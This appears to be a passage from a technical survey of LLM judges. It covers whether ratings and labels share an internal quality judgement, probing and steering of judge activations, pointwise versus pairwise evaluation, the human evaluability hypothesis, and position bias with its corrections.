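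To steer a model, the researchers took the average difference in the shared components' activity between good and bad items on one task, doubled it, and added it while the model worked on another task. A difference taken from grammar ratings raised the expected rating for entailment from 2.75 to 4.94 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.32 to 4.98 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-3-12B, random changes of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs. This is good evidence that the models represent "good" in a similar way when they rate grammar and entailment.

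Both of those tasks use ratings, though. When Feldhus and colleagues took the difference from yes/no questions about similarity and added it while the models rated similarity, steering failed in all five models. Changes in the expected rating ranged from −0.78 to +0.43 points, and the rating fell in three models.

Feldhus and colleagues count this failure as support for their view. They argue that the added difference carries the judgement but can't turn a category into a number, because the output stage does that. The successful steering makes this hard to accept, because the output stage for ratings was in place both times and responded strongly to a difference taken from another rating task. Steering failed when the difference came from a label prompt. The simpler explanation is that the shared components represent "good" differently in the two formats. Feldhus and colleagues come close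 to this in an appendix, where they attribute the failure to "a missing steerable direction".

Copying activity from label prompts into rating prompts also worked poorly. The expected rating rose for most items in 17 of 24 combinations, but usually only slightly. The most likely rating reached 4 or 5 for fewer than 7% of items, except for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench (58.1%) and Gemma-3-12B on similarity (37.9%). For Qwen2.5-7B on grammar, activity from a confident "Yes" lowered the average expected rating from 2.29 to 1.65, even though copying from rating prompts into label prompts had flipped every label.

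Feldhus and colleagues had predicted a weak effect here because five ratings compete. But steering with a difference from another rating task worked even with five ratings. That steering used a doubled signal, so the comparison isn't exact.

These experiments support a weaker claim than the one in the study's title. Ratings and labels use some of the same components, and different rating tasks use a shared representation of quality. Only Qwen2.5-7B transfers reliably from ratings to labels across most tasks, and even that model fails to transfer from labels to ratings. For the other models, a shared component that depends on the format explains the results at least as well as a faulty output stage does.

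### Reading scores from internal activity

If a model's internal assessment is better than its verdict, it should be possible to read that assessment directly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) begins by showing how much information a written grade can lose. Twelve judges graded the same answers ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their most common grade in 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer a higher grade in only 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in about 42%.

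They then tried three replacements for the written grade: the expected rating described above, the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is good, and the prediction of a *linear probe*. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained here to predict quality from the model's internal activity.

For Phi-4, a general-purpose model, written grades from 1 to 10 picked the better answer in 74% of pairs on average, with ties broken at random. Expected ratings picked it in 80%, the probability of "yes" in 76%, and probes in 79–80%. For Qwen3-14B, the expected rating did worse than the written grade (64% against 74%), but probes reached 78%. Rounding an assessment to one written number loses information, which is part of what the shared-judgement view claims.

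Feldhus and colleagues tried their own readout, which needs no human labels and uses a single direction in the activity of one attention head. On RewardBench, its rank correlation with human labels was higher than the written rating's in four of five models, but only by 0.003 to 0.022. They read every score from a rating prompt, so the result doesn't show whether a yes/no prompt would yield the same score for the same answer.

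Another problem with probes as evidence is that a probe trained on labelled examples may learn to make the judgement itself from information in the model, instead of detecting a judgement the model has made. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, partly avoid this with a probe that needs no labels. They gave a model two texts and a sentence saying that the better one is Choice 1, then the same sentence ending in Choice 2. They subtracted the model's internal activity for one ending from its activity for the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most across many examples.

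This probe beat ordinary prompted comparisons in all but one test, which used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes found on six different tasks mostly pointed in similar directions. On one of those tasks, a test of common sense about time, the probes from the other five all scored about 0.95 out of 1.

That is the strongest sign of a general judgement inside a model, because the probe was trained without labels. But all of these tasks used pairwise comparison, so they show that the probe carries over between subjects but don't test whether it carries over between formats. Maiya and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses this direction when it judges.

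*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), the largest study of this kind, also uses pairs of answers. It tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where fine-tuned judges did very badly in the earlier cross-tests. The judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders, while a probe trained on their activity was right 84.6% of the time.

Much of that gap could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9% on this test. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. So a judge that picks the wrong answer because of a surface cue often still contains information that points to the right one. They caution that this doesn't show that the judge used the information.

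The advantage also depends on the test. On JudgeBench, the first probe tested scored 54.0%, while the ordinary verdicts scored 54.5%. On two tasks where judges scored single answers against a rubric, reading the internal activity gave no advantage.

Their interventions also give some support to the rival reading. Changing a model's activity could first reliably flip the verdict about 58% of the way through the network in pairwise comparisons, but at 90–100% when the model scored a single answer. If a single assessment served every format, it would probably form at a similar depth in each. The tasks differed as well as the formats, so this evidence is only suggestive.

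A judge model's internal representations can also be biased by surface details. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed surface details of answers without changing their content, such as by adding the label "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front. In three open models that scored answers from 1 to 10, they found directions in the middle and later layers that correspond to these biases. Adding one of these directions made a model score a clean answer as if it had the biasing detail, and subtracting it restored the normal score for an answer that did have the detail. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. A score read from these layers could therefore contain the same biases as the written score, and repairing only the output stage would not remove them.

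### Judges fine-tuned on one format

The tracing experiments don't directly test format overfitting, because all five models were general instruction-tuned models and none had learned to judge in a single format. Girrbach and colleagues tested a more relevant model, the fine-tuned judge Prometheus-2-7B. It normally writes feedback and then a grade, and in that form it picked the better answer in 66% of pairs. When asked for only a number or only "yes" or "no", it didn't follow the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 0% and 7%, respectively. A probe on its internal activity reached 73% accuracy.

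Here the judge clearly had usable information about quality that it couldn't express in the new format. The same problem could explain why the older fine-tuned judges described above transferred poorly. But this judge failed to produce a valid verdict, and the probe had training labels to learn from. Not all fine-tuned judges fail this way. Selene-1, a larger judge with 70 billion parameters, reached 82% with expected ratings and 74% with yes/no questions.

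The experiments by Feldhus and colleagues also test only a small change of format. A rating and a label both concern one item, and the model reads the same text for both. Choosing between two answers or ranking five requires comparison, which may use a different circuit from the one found for single items. The models also answered immediately, whereas many generative judges write out their reasoning first. Determining whether training on pairs leaves the shared part intact would require tracing the same model before and after that training.

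## The view that the format changes what is being judged

The shared-judgment view attributes disagreement between formats to the final step, when a model turns its assessment into a reply. A rival view holds that the disagreement starts earlier, because the qualities a judge notices and the weight it gives them depend on whether it reads an answer alone or beside others. Grades and comparisons would then not share a single standard, and a judge trained on pairs would learn a standard that applies only to pairs.

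Answer C in the pasta example is wrong but long and thorough. A judge that reads C alone might check its claims and give it a low grade. If the same judge compares C with the one-line answer B, C's length stands out most, and the judge might prefer C.

### Luce's condition

Choice theory offers an exact test of whether each option has a fixed strength of its own. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing A from a set of options *S* is

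$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{v_A}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

where *v* is the strength of an option. The odds between A and B are then *v*_A / *v*_B, whatever else is in the set. A new option may take choices from both, but it must leave their relative odds alone.

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models meet this condition, with *v* = e^*r*. For the scores used earlier, the odds of A over B are about 2.7 to 1 whether or not C is an option.

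If a judge's odds of choosing A over B change when C is added, the judge isn't simply giving each answer one fixed score. The change may still be sensible. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the commuter should still drive half the time, but Luce's condition implies that they would drive only a third of the time.

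Tripathi and colleagues tested for a more drastic failure, in which the order of A and B reverses. They had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with a different answer. The order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced answer came first in the list, the rates rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. In pairwise comparisons, the models also preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases. A judge using a single scale of quality would produce neither the reversals nor the inconsistent preferences if it made no errors, but with some random error it would produce both. The study doesn't report how often the order reverses when a model ranks the same list again.

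Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did separate the effect from random error in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, although for a different task. Their model, Jev, sorts texts such as bank customers' messages into the categories it is given and returns a probability for each. They repeated their measurements so they could subtract the variation between runs. Adding even an absurd category, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds between the right category and its closest rival by a factor of about 1.2.

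Some of these violations were sensible. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong category, the probability of the right one fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. Under Luce's condition, it would have fallen to about 49%. Asking a separate yes/no question about each category made the odds almost perfectly stable, as Luce's condition requires, but the model then picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often.

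### Separate and joint evaluation in people

Psychologists have studied the same question in people. In *joint evaluation*, a person sees the options side by side, while in *separate evaluation*, each person sees only one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students how much they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. Hsee told everyone that lower distortion means better sound.

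Half the students also learned that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

| What students saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | $228 | $204 |
| One player | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with the market range | $222 | $186 |
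| One player, with the market range | $222 | $177 |

When students didn't know the range of distortion values, their preference reversed between seeing one player and seeing both. Most had some idea whether 20 discs was a lot, but few could tell whether 0.01% distortion was good. Students who saw one player therefore relied on its capacity, while those who saw both could tell that one had less than a third of the other's distortion. Once students knew the range, they could judge the distortion of a single player, and the reversal disappeared. The evaluability hypothesis is the more general claim that qualities that are hard to judge in isolation gain influence when people can compare options.

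This is weaker support for the format view than it first appears. The students presumably wanted good sound all along, but those who saw only one player lacked the information to act on that preference. The difference in information is enough to explain the reversal, even if the students used the same criterion in both formats.

Separate evaluation is sometimes clearly at fault. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set containing the same 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one. In other cases, it is harder to tell which mode is at fault. In an experiment that Hsee and colleagues review, people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbor. In joint evaluation, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor more acceptable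 than $500 each. In separate evaluation, 71% rated the equal split higher. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that such experiments don't show whether either mode is reliable.

### Attractive wrong answers in pairs

The view that the format changes what a judge model judges owes much to *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024). They ran the same models as pointwise and pairwise judges on answer pairs from the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong answer looks better, and from MT-Bench, which has ordinary answers and human preferences.

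On LLMBar, models judged more accurately when they scored answers separately. GPT-3.5 was right on 52.4% of pairs when it scored each answer alone and 36.1% when it compared them. Comparing lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 78.1% to 68.0%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.8% to 85.9%. On MT-Bench, comparing was more accurate in every case, by 5 to 17 points, partly because the separate scores were whole numbers, which often tie. Jeong and colleagues used finer scores on ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench, where GPT-4o was 3.6 points more accurate when comparing, against 17.1 on MT-Bench.

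Jeong and colleagues argue that comparison amplifies existing biases, such as a preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. The LLMBar pairs combine several attractive features, so the accuracy figures don't show which ones caused the errors. But the judges' explanations suggest that they often noticed flaws and gave them too little weight. Of 100 explanations for wrong pairwise verdicts, 64 accurately described the flaw in the answer the judge chose.

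PREPAIR, a proposed remedy, has the judge analyse each answer in isolation, then compare the answers using both analyses. This raised GPT-3.5's score on LLMBar from 36.1% to 54.2%. In one case, the instruction was to give an example of artificial intelligence. When GPT-3.5 compared the answers directly, it chose a broad list of applications over a single example, a robotic vacuum cleaner. When it analysed the list alone, it identified the requirement to give one example.

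In a control, GPT-3.5 wrote the same kind of individual analyses with both answers in view and reached only 37.6%. So the presence of the other answer affected the analysis itself, before any verdict, which is hard to explain if formats differ only in their output stage. But the benefit almost vanished with GPT-4o, which gained 0.3 points from PREPAIR and the same from the control.

These comparisons change both the *evaluation mode* (joint or separate) and the *evaluation scale* (the kind of response), a distinction Hsee and colleagues draw. Hsee asked for a price in both modes, whereas Jeong and colleagues asked for a score in separate evaluation and a winner in joint evaluation. The data of Wang, Zhang and Choi allow a cleaner comparison, because their judges also scored two answers in a single reply. The table gives accuracy on two parts of RewardBench for judges that wrote no reasoning.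 "Chat Hard" consists mostly of LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Chat, scored separately | Chat, scored together | Chat Hard, scored separately | Chat Hard, scored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.3 | 97.8 | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 91.1 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 92.2 | 93.0 | 54.4 | 43.0 |

With the kind of response held fixed, all four judges did 9 to 14 points worse on the tricky pairs when they saw both answers, and none did worse on the ordinary pairs. This is good evidence that the mode itself matters. Other things matter too, since GPT-4o got 79.4% on Chat Hard when it saw both answers and only named the winner.

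Three of these judges are general-purpose models, and Prometheus-2 can both grade and compare. A judge's verdicts can therefore depend on the format even if it wasn't trained on only one. When a judge trained only on pairs does badly at scoring, its training may not be the only cause.

### Adding a feature that should not matter

A more direct way to test for distraction is to alter one irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, instructing it to keep the factual content the same, including any mistakes, and had the judge compare the two answers again.

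The gap between formats reported earlier was similar for all four judges, which came from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The added features reversed between 32% and 38% of pairwise preferences, but only 9% to 10% of those based on scores. Size made no consistent difference. In pairwise comparisons, the larger Llama judge was easier to sway than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen judge was harder to sway.

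One might object that the scores were too coarse to register tone. On pairs of equally good answers, the judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but they gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, so the scores would rarely reverse the order of two answers.

Another of their experiments partly answers this. They wrote prompts with three formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check whether answers obeyed. In each pair, one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke at least one. Pairwise comparison and scoring both generally identified the better answer. When the worse answer was made more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but scoring accuracy held steady. Scoring could therefore distinguish the better answer without being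 swayed by tone. This is the strongest result in the study, because the criterion was explicit and a program supplied the labels.

Newer models can still be swayed when they compare two answers. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with equivalent content, one of which had what looked like citations. On HotpotQA questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, while a Claude model chose it 50.9% of the time and a DeepSeek model 47.2%. Extra length didn't account for the effect, and source labels alone produced much of it.

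In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested both formats for speech. They made recordings 6 decibels louder without changing anything else. All five judges that could compare pairs favoured the louder version, on average 57.8% of the time with ties counted as half. Scores for single recordings showed no such consistent pattern. One judge, SQ-LLM, gave the two versions identical scores but preferred the louder one in pairs.

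The evaluability hypothesis fits this result well. Loudness is hard to rate alone but obvious in a comparison. Comparison would then give more influence to any difference that is hard to judge alone, even if it is unrelated to quality.

### Criteria that change from one answer to the next

Reading answers one at a time doesn't guarantee a constant standard either. Hsee found that people thought a friend was more generous for giving a $45 scarf than a $55 coat, when scarves in the shop cost up to $50 and coats up to $500. They compared each gift with others of its kind. A pointwise judge could similarly grade pasta answer C on thoroughness and answer B on concision.

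Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, tested a way to prevent this. Their judge was Qwen3-Max, a general-purpose model that scored every answer separately, in one of three ways:

- It analysed the answer and gave a score, with no request for criteria.
- It read the question and the answer, wrote criteria, then scored the answer by them.
- It wrote criteria from the question alone, then used the same criteria for every answer.

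The last method did best on all three benchmarks. Compared with scoring without stated criteria, it gained 0.6 points on RewardBench, which has two answers per question, 3.1 on RewardBench 2, which has four, and 3.2 on RM-Bench, which has six. It beat the other method with written criteria by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively, a comparison that isolates the effect of keeping the criteria fixed.

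Hu and colleagues conclude that fixed criteria help more as the number of answers grows. This makes sense, since every additional answer is another chance for the standard to shift, but the evidence is thin. The benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in the number of answers, and at 90% on RewardBench there was little room to improve. A better test would use one set of questions and vary only the number of answers to each. The study also doesn't directly test the effect of seeing answers together, because the judge saw only one at a time. It matters here mainly because some disagreement between formats could come from an unstable standard in pointwise scoring, and a fixed rubric can reduce that instability. SAGE, a test of judge consistency covered in a later section, also found that a fixed rubric makes verdicts more stable.

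### Useful context and distraction

A judge can be right to change its verdict after seeing a second answer. Suppose it reads pasta answer C alone and gives it 4 out of 5 because the explanation is detailed and seems coherent. It then reads answer A, which includes the fact that water boils below 100 °C on a mountain. This exposes C's mistaken assumption that the water must reach 100 °C. The judge now prefers A by a wide margin, though its criterion is still correctness.

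Comparing answers often reveals real differences that pointwise scoring misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which a judge had given both answers the same score although the reference labels favoured one. When asked to compare them, the judge made a choice in 97.9% of cases, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

We can't tell from the change in the verdict alone whether the second answer helped or distracted the judge, but we can by checking the verdict against an independent label, as in the formatting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. Human preferences are a common substitute when no such label exists. Huo and colleagues found that judges preferred more elaborately worded speech to a plainer version with the same meaning 70.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for human listeners, which suggests that the judges gave the wording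 too much weight. But people can be distracted too. The listeners preferred the louder of two otherwise identical recordings 61.2% of the time, slightly more often than the judges did.

Some verdicts change for reasons other than context or distraction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two answers' scores was only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models still named winners when they compared the answers, and the winner changed between runs on many questions where the scores were nearly equal. If the models had consistently preferred the assertive answer, that would suggest they were weighing qualities differently, but a winner that changes between runs looks more like a forced guess.

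Hsee's experiment with the market range suggests a further test. A researcher could take a pair of answers on which a judge's scores and its comparison disagree, and have the judge score answer C again with the relevant fact from the other answer, but without that answer itself. If the judge lowers its grade for C, the comparison had supplied missing evidence, and one criterion can explain both verdicts. If the judge accepts the fact but doesn't change the grade, seeing the answers together probably changed the judge's criterion.

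## How the order of answers sways a judge

A judge model shows position bias if it prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first. This is the clearest case of a judge using format instead of content, because an answer's position has no bearing on its quality. Most other surface cues are more ambiguous, since a longer or more assertive answer may also be a better one.

### Accuracy in one order and in both

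Suppose a judge must pick a winner from each pair of answers in a test. One answer in each pair is correct, and it comes first half the time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%. If it sees every pair in both orders, it is right once and wrong once on each pair. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judges correctly in both orders, is therefore 0%, and its verdict changes with the order on every pair.

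A judge that picks at random also scores 50% when it sees each pair in only one order. When it sees each pair in both orders, it is right both times on 25% of pairs on average (½ × ½), wrong both times on another 25%, and changes its verdict on the remaining 50%.

More generally, let *a* be the accuracy averaged over both orders, *c* the position-consistent accuracy and *r* the share of reversals. A reversed pair always includes one correct verdict out of two, so

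$$a = c + \frac{r}{2}$$

A test in a single order estimates *a* but gives no information about *r*. The table shows how much such a test can miss, assuming the longer answer is correct half the time, including among the pairs the judge can't decide.

| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Correct in both orders | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first slot | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
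| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knows half the answers, otherwise picks the first slot | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows half the answers, otherwise picks the longer one | 75% | 75% | 0% |

A judge that chose at random would often reverse its verdict when the answers were swapped, so reversals alone don't prove that a judge favours one position. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) also repeated identical prompts to see how much verdicts varied by chance, and checked which position the inconsistent verdicts favoured. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and concluded that chance didn't explain the bias of the capable ones. The same judge could favour different positions on different tasks.

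### Recent measurements on pairs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, mostly towards the first answer. This bias varies much more among newer judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three newer judges compare summaries in both orders. The table counts the cases where a judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different summary each time.

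| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |

In these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never favoured the first slot. Random error would split them about evenly between the two slots, so the model's reversals come from a strong preference for the second.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study in *DIAL*, collecting over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every comparison in both orders. The estimated biases again differed in both size and direction, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was still among the most order-sensitive judges.

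By contrast, Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible in five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test on 50 pairs of identical answers, with ties allowed, the shares of verdicts for the first and second slots differed by at most 0.04. But identical answers are an easy case, because a judge can detect that they match and return a tie. In the same study, judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the two verdicts disagreed raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points. Some of its verdicts must therefore have changed between calls, although some of those changes may have been random.

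Larger models and reasoning seem to reduce position bias, at least on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions through all four positions. When models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15.3 points between positions for Qwen3-1.7B and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3-1.7B's variation to 5.1 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length was almost unaffected by position.

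Reasoning has a less clear effect when a model compares two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much the probabilities a judge gave to each verdict changed when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average change was about 0.09 with or without written reasoning. But the average squared change, which gives large changes more weight, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without. Written reasoning tends to make a judge more certain of its verdict, so when the order changes the verdict, the judge can go from near certainty about one answer to near certainty about the other.

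Position bias also depends on the kind of verdict the judge has to give. Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 0.36 when it named a winner after reasoning, but 0.20 when it scored both answers in one reply. Both prompts showed it the same two answers, so much of its bias came from how it had to respond.

### Lists and scoring rubrics

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested GPT-4o on lists of six or seven answers. In one prompt, they asked it to compare every pair and then write a ranked list, and they took verdicts from both the comparisons and the list. In another, they asked for the ranked list directly.

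The first number in each table cell measures how strongly an answer's position is linked to the verdict, where 0 means no link. The second is accuracy on pairs of answers from the list.

| Source of the verdicts | Nectar | RM-Bench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise step | 0.086; 80.4% | 0.079; 62.1% | 0.033; 80.8% |
| List after the pairwise step | 0.092; 82.2% | 0.100; 62.4% | 0.041; 83.7% |
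| List written directly | 0.118; 86.1% | 0.105; 69.9% | 0.056; 86.8% |

The direct list had the most position bias on all three datasets, and the pairwise step had the least. But the direct list was also the most accurate, by 3 to 8 points. GPT-4o favoured earlier answers with all three methods. The next section covers this tendency in much longer lists.

Scoring one answer at a time (pointwise scoring) removes the order of answers, but the prompt often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and that list has an order too. The judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, put the descriptions of five scores in ten different orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would then pick each position about 20% of the time.

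On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt twice, once by their average score over the ten arrangements and once by their average score over ten runs with the usual order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A cosmetic choice can therefore change which answer is selected when people use such scores to pick the best of several.

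A consistent preference for a position explains only part of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no such preference, but the answer it scored highest still changed on 21–38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the order affecting individual answers' scores differently. Ties may also contribute. Repeating one order gives nearly the same whole-number scores each time, so tied answers tend to stay tied, while averaging over different orders can separate them.

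The order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect scores. When a judge scored a text on four or six criteria in one reply, a criterion's position in the list affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. In the most extreme case, the average score for one criterion moved by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Fixing the order of the score descriptions wouldn't remove this effect.

### How training creates or reduces the bias

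Training can teach a judge to favour a slot if the winning answer appears there more often. The loss for a generative judge, given earlier, is −log π(*l* | *s*), where π is the probability it gives to the correct letter. Suppose the winner is in slot A in 70% of training pairs and the model can't distinguish the better answer from the worse one. Giving both letters a probability of 0.5 results in an average loss of 0.69. Giving A a probability of 0.7 lowers the loss to 0.61, so training pushes the model to favour slot A.

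Showing every pair in both orders removes this incentive. Giving A a probability of 0.7 would now produce an average loss of 0.78, so an even split is best when the model can't tell the answers apart. A small remaining preference can still have a large effect. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.51 on every pair it can't decide, and always outputs the more likely letter, it will pick A on all of them.

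Examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples, the variation in Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy between positions rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They suggest the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed. GPT-5.2's variation fell slightly, from 3.6 to 2.2 points.

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) tested training on both orders. They added copies of the training examples that swapped the answers, their scores and any references to "answer 1" or "answer 2" in the explanations. For a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples, the share of consistent verdicts rose from 73.5% to 78.9%, and the share of pairs on which the judge favoured whichever answer came first fell from 19.8% to 15.3%.

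These gains may come partly from the larger number of examples. Using 10,000 original examples without swaps raised consistency about as much, to 78.3%. Swapping is still useful because it needs no new labels, but it barely improved the verdicts' agreement with GPT-4, which rose from 75.9% to 76.5%.

A more direct method is to use reinforcement learning to reward a judge for picking the same answer in either order. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rewards for verdicts that are both correct and consistent across orders, as in the judge J1, which a later section covers.

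The JudgeLM experiments also link position bias to format overfitting. Only some prompts included a reference answer. A judge trained without references favoured the first slot on 19.8% of pairs when tested without them, but on 29.4% when the test prompts included them. A judge trained with references did so on only 11.6% of the same pairs with references. The extra information should have made the task easier, so the unfamiliar prompt probably made the first judge rely more on position. The opposite mismatch had little effect, as the judge trained with references favoured the first slot on 20.9% of pairs when tested without them, close to the 19.8% for the judge trained without them.

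### Swapping and averaging

A common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This doubles the number of judgments and ignores how strong each preference was. A judge may favor A with near certainty in one order and B only slightly in the other, which is better evidence for A than for a tie.

When a judge sees a pair of answers in both orders, averaging its probabilities before choosing a winner keeps information that is lost when two separate verdicts are combined. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which reasoned before its verdict and could declare a tie. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities first. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points, from 88.1% to 88.4%, probably because its verdicts in the two orders disagreed less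 often.

To see why averaging works, add an order term *b* to the Bradley-Terry model, as Cai and colleagues do:

$$P(A \succ B) = \begin{cases} \sigma(r_A - r_B + b) & \text{if A comes first} \\ \sigma(r_A - r_B - b) & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

A positive *b* means that the judge favours the first slot. If *b* is 1.5 and pasta answers A and B have their earlier scores of 2 and 1, the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.92 when A comes first, but only 0.38 when A comes second. Swapping the order therefore reverses the more likely verdict. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.65, which correctly favours A.

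The average gives the right winner but not the right strength of preference. Without the order effect, the probability would be σ(1), or 0.73. Cai and colleagues also show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. They instead estimate *b* for each judge and use the scores left after removing it.

This method doesn't require the judge to see every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that the first answer wins are *r*_A − *r*_B + *b*, *r*_B − *r*_C + *b* and *r*_C − *r*_A + *b*. Adding them cancels the scores and leaves 3*b*. In tests with five order-sensitive judges, Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. Their method still predicted human preferences about as well as before, while a method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse.

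The main weakness is assuming that a judge has the same *b* on every pair. Shi and colleagues found that the slot a judge favours can change with the task, which a single *b* can't capture. In simulations where *b* varied between pairs, the rankings became less accurate but were still more accurate than those that ignored order.

For rubrics, averaging over a few random orders works almost as well as using a balanced set. In tests by Xu and colleagues, three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in correlation with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, but giving the judge worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

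Scalar reward models don't need any of these remedies, because they score each answer separately. Even a model that scored answers only by length would be consistent across orders, so this consistency isn't evidence that a reward model has learned the criterion.

### Whether position bias means shallow judging

A judge can have learned the criterion and still reverse its verdict when the answers swap places. In the pasta example, with the order term *b* at 1.5, swapping A and B, whose scores differ by 1, changes which one the judge is more likely to pick. Between A and C, whose scores differ by 2, the judge picks A with probability 0.97 when A comes first and 0.62 when A comes second. The bias is the same for both pairs, but it reverses the likelier verdict only when the difference in quality is smaller than *b*.

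Shi and colleagues found that judges were much less consistent when two answers were close in quality, while answer length had little effect. However, part of this result comes from how they measured quality. They used the judge's own win rates and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would give every system a 50% win rate, so the measured difference in quality would be zero however much the answers differed. An independent measure of quality would make the evidence stronger.

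The kind of pair on which a judge reverses its verdict when the answers are swapped matters more than how often it does so. A judge that reverses only on close pairs may be using position to break near-ties. Frequent reversals between a correct answer and an obviously wrong one would be much stronger evidence of shallow judging, provided the judge understands the question and can give a valid verdict.

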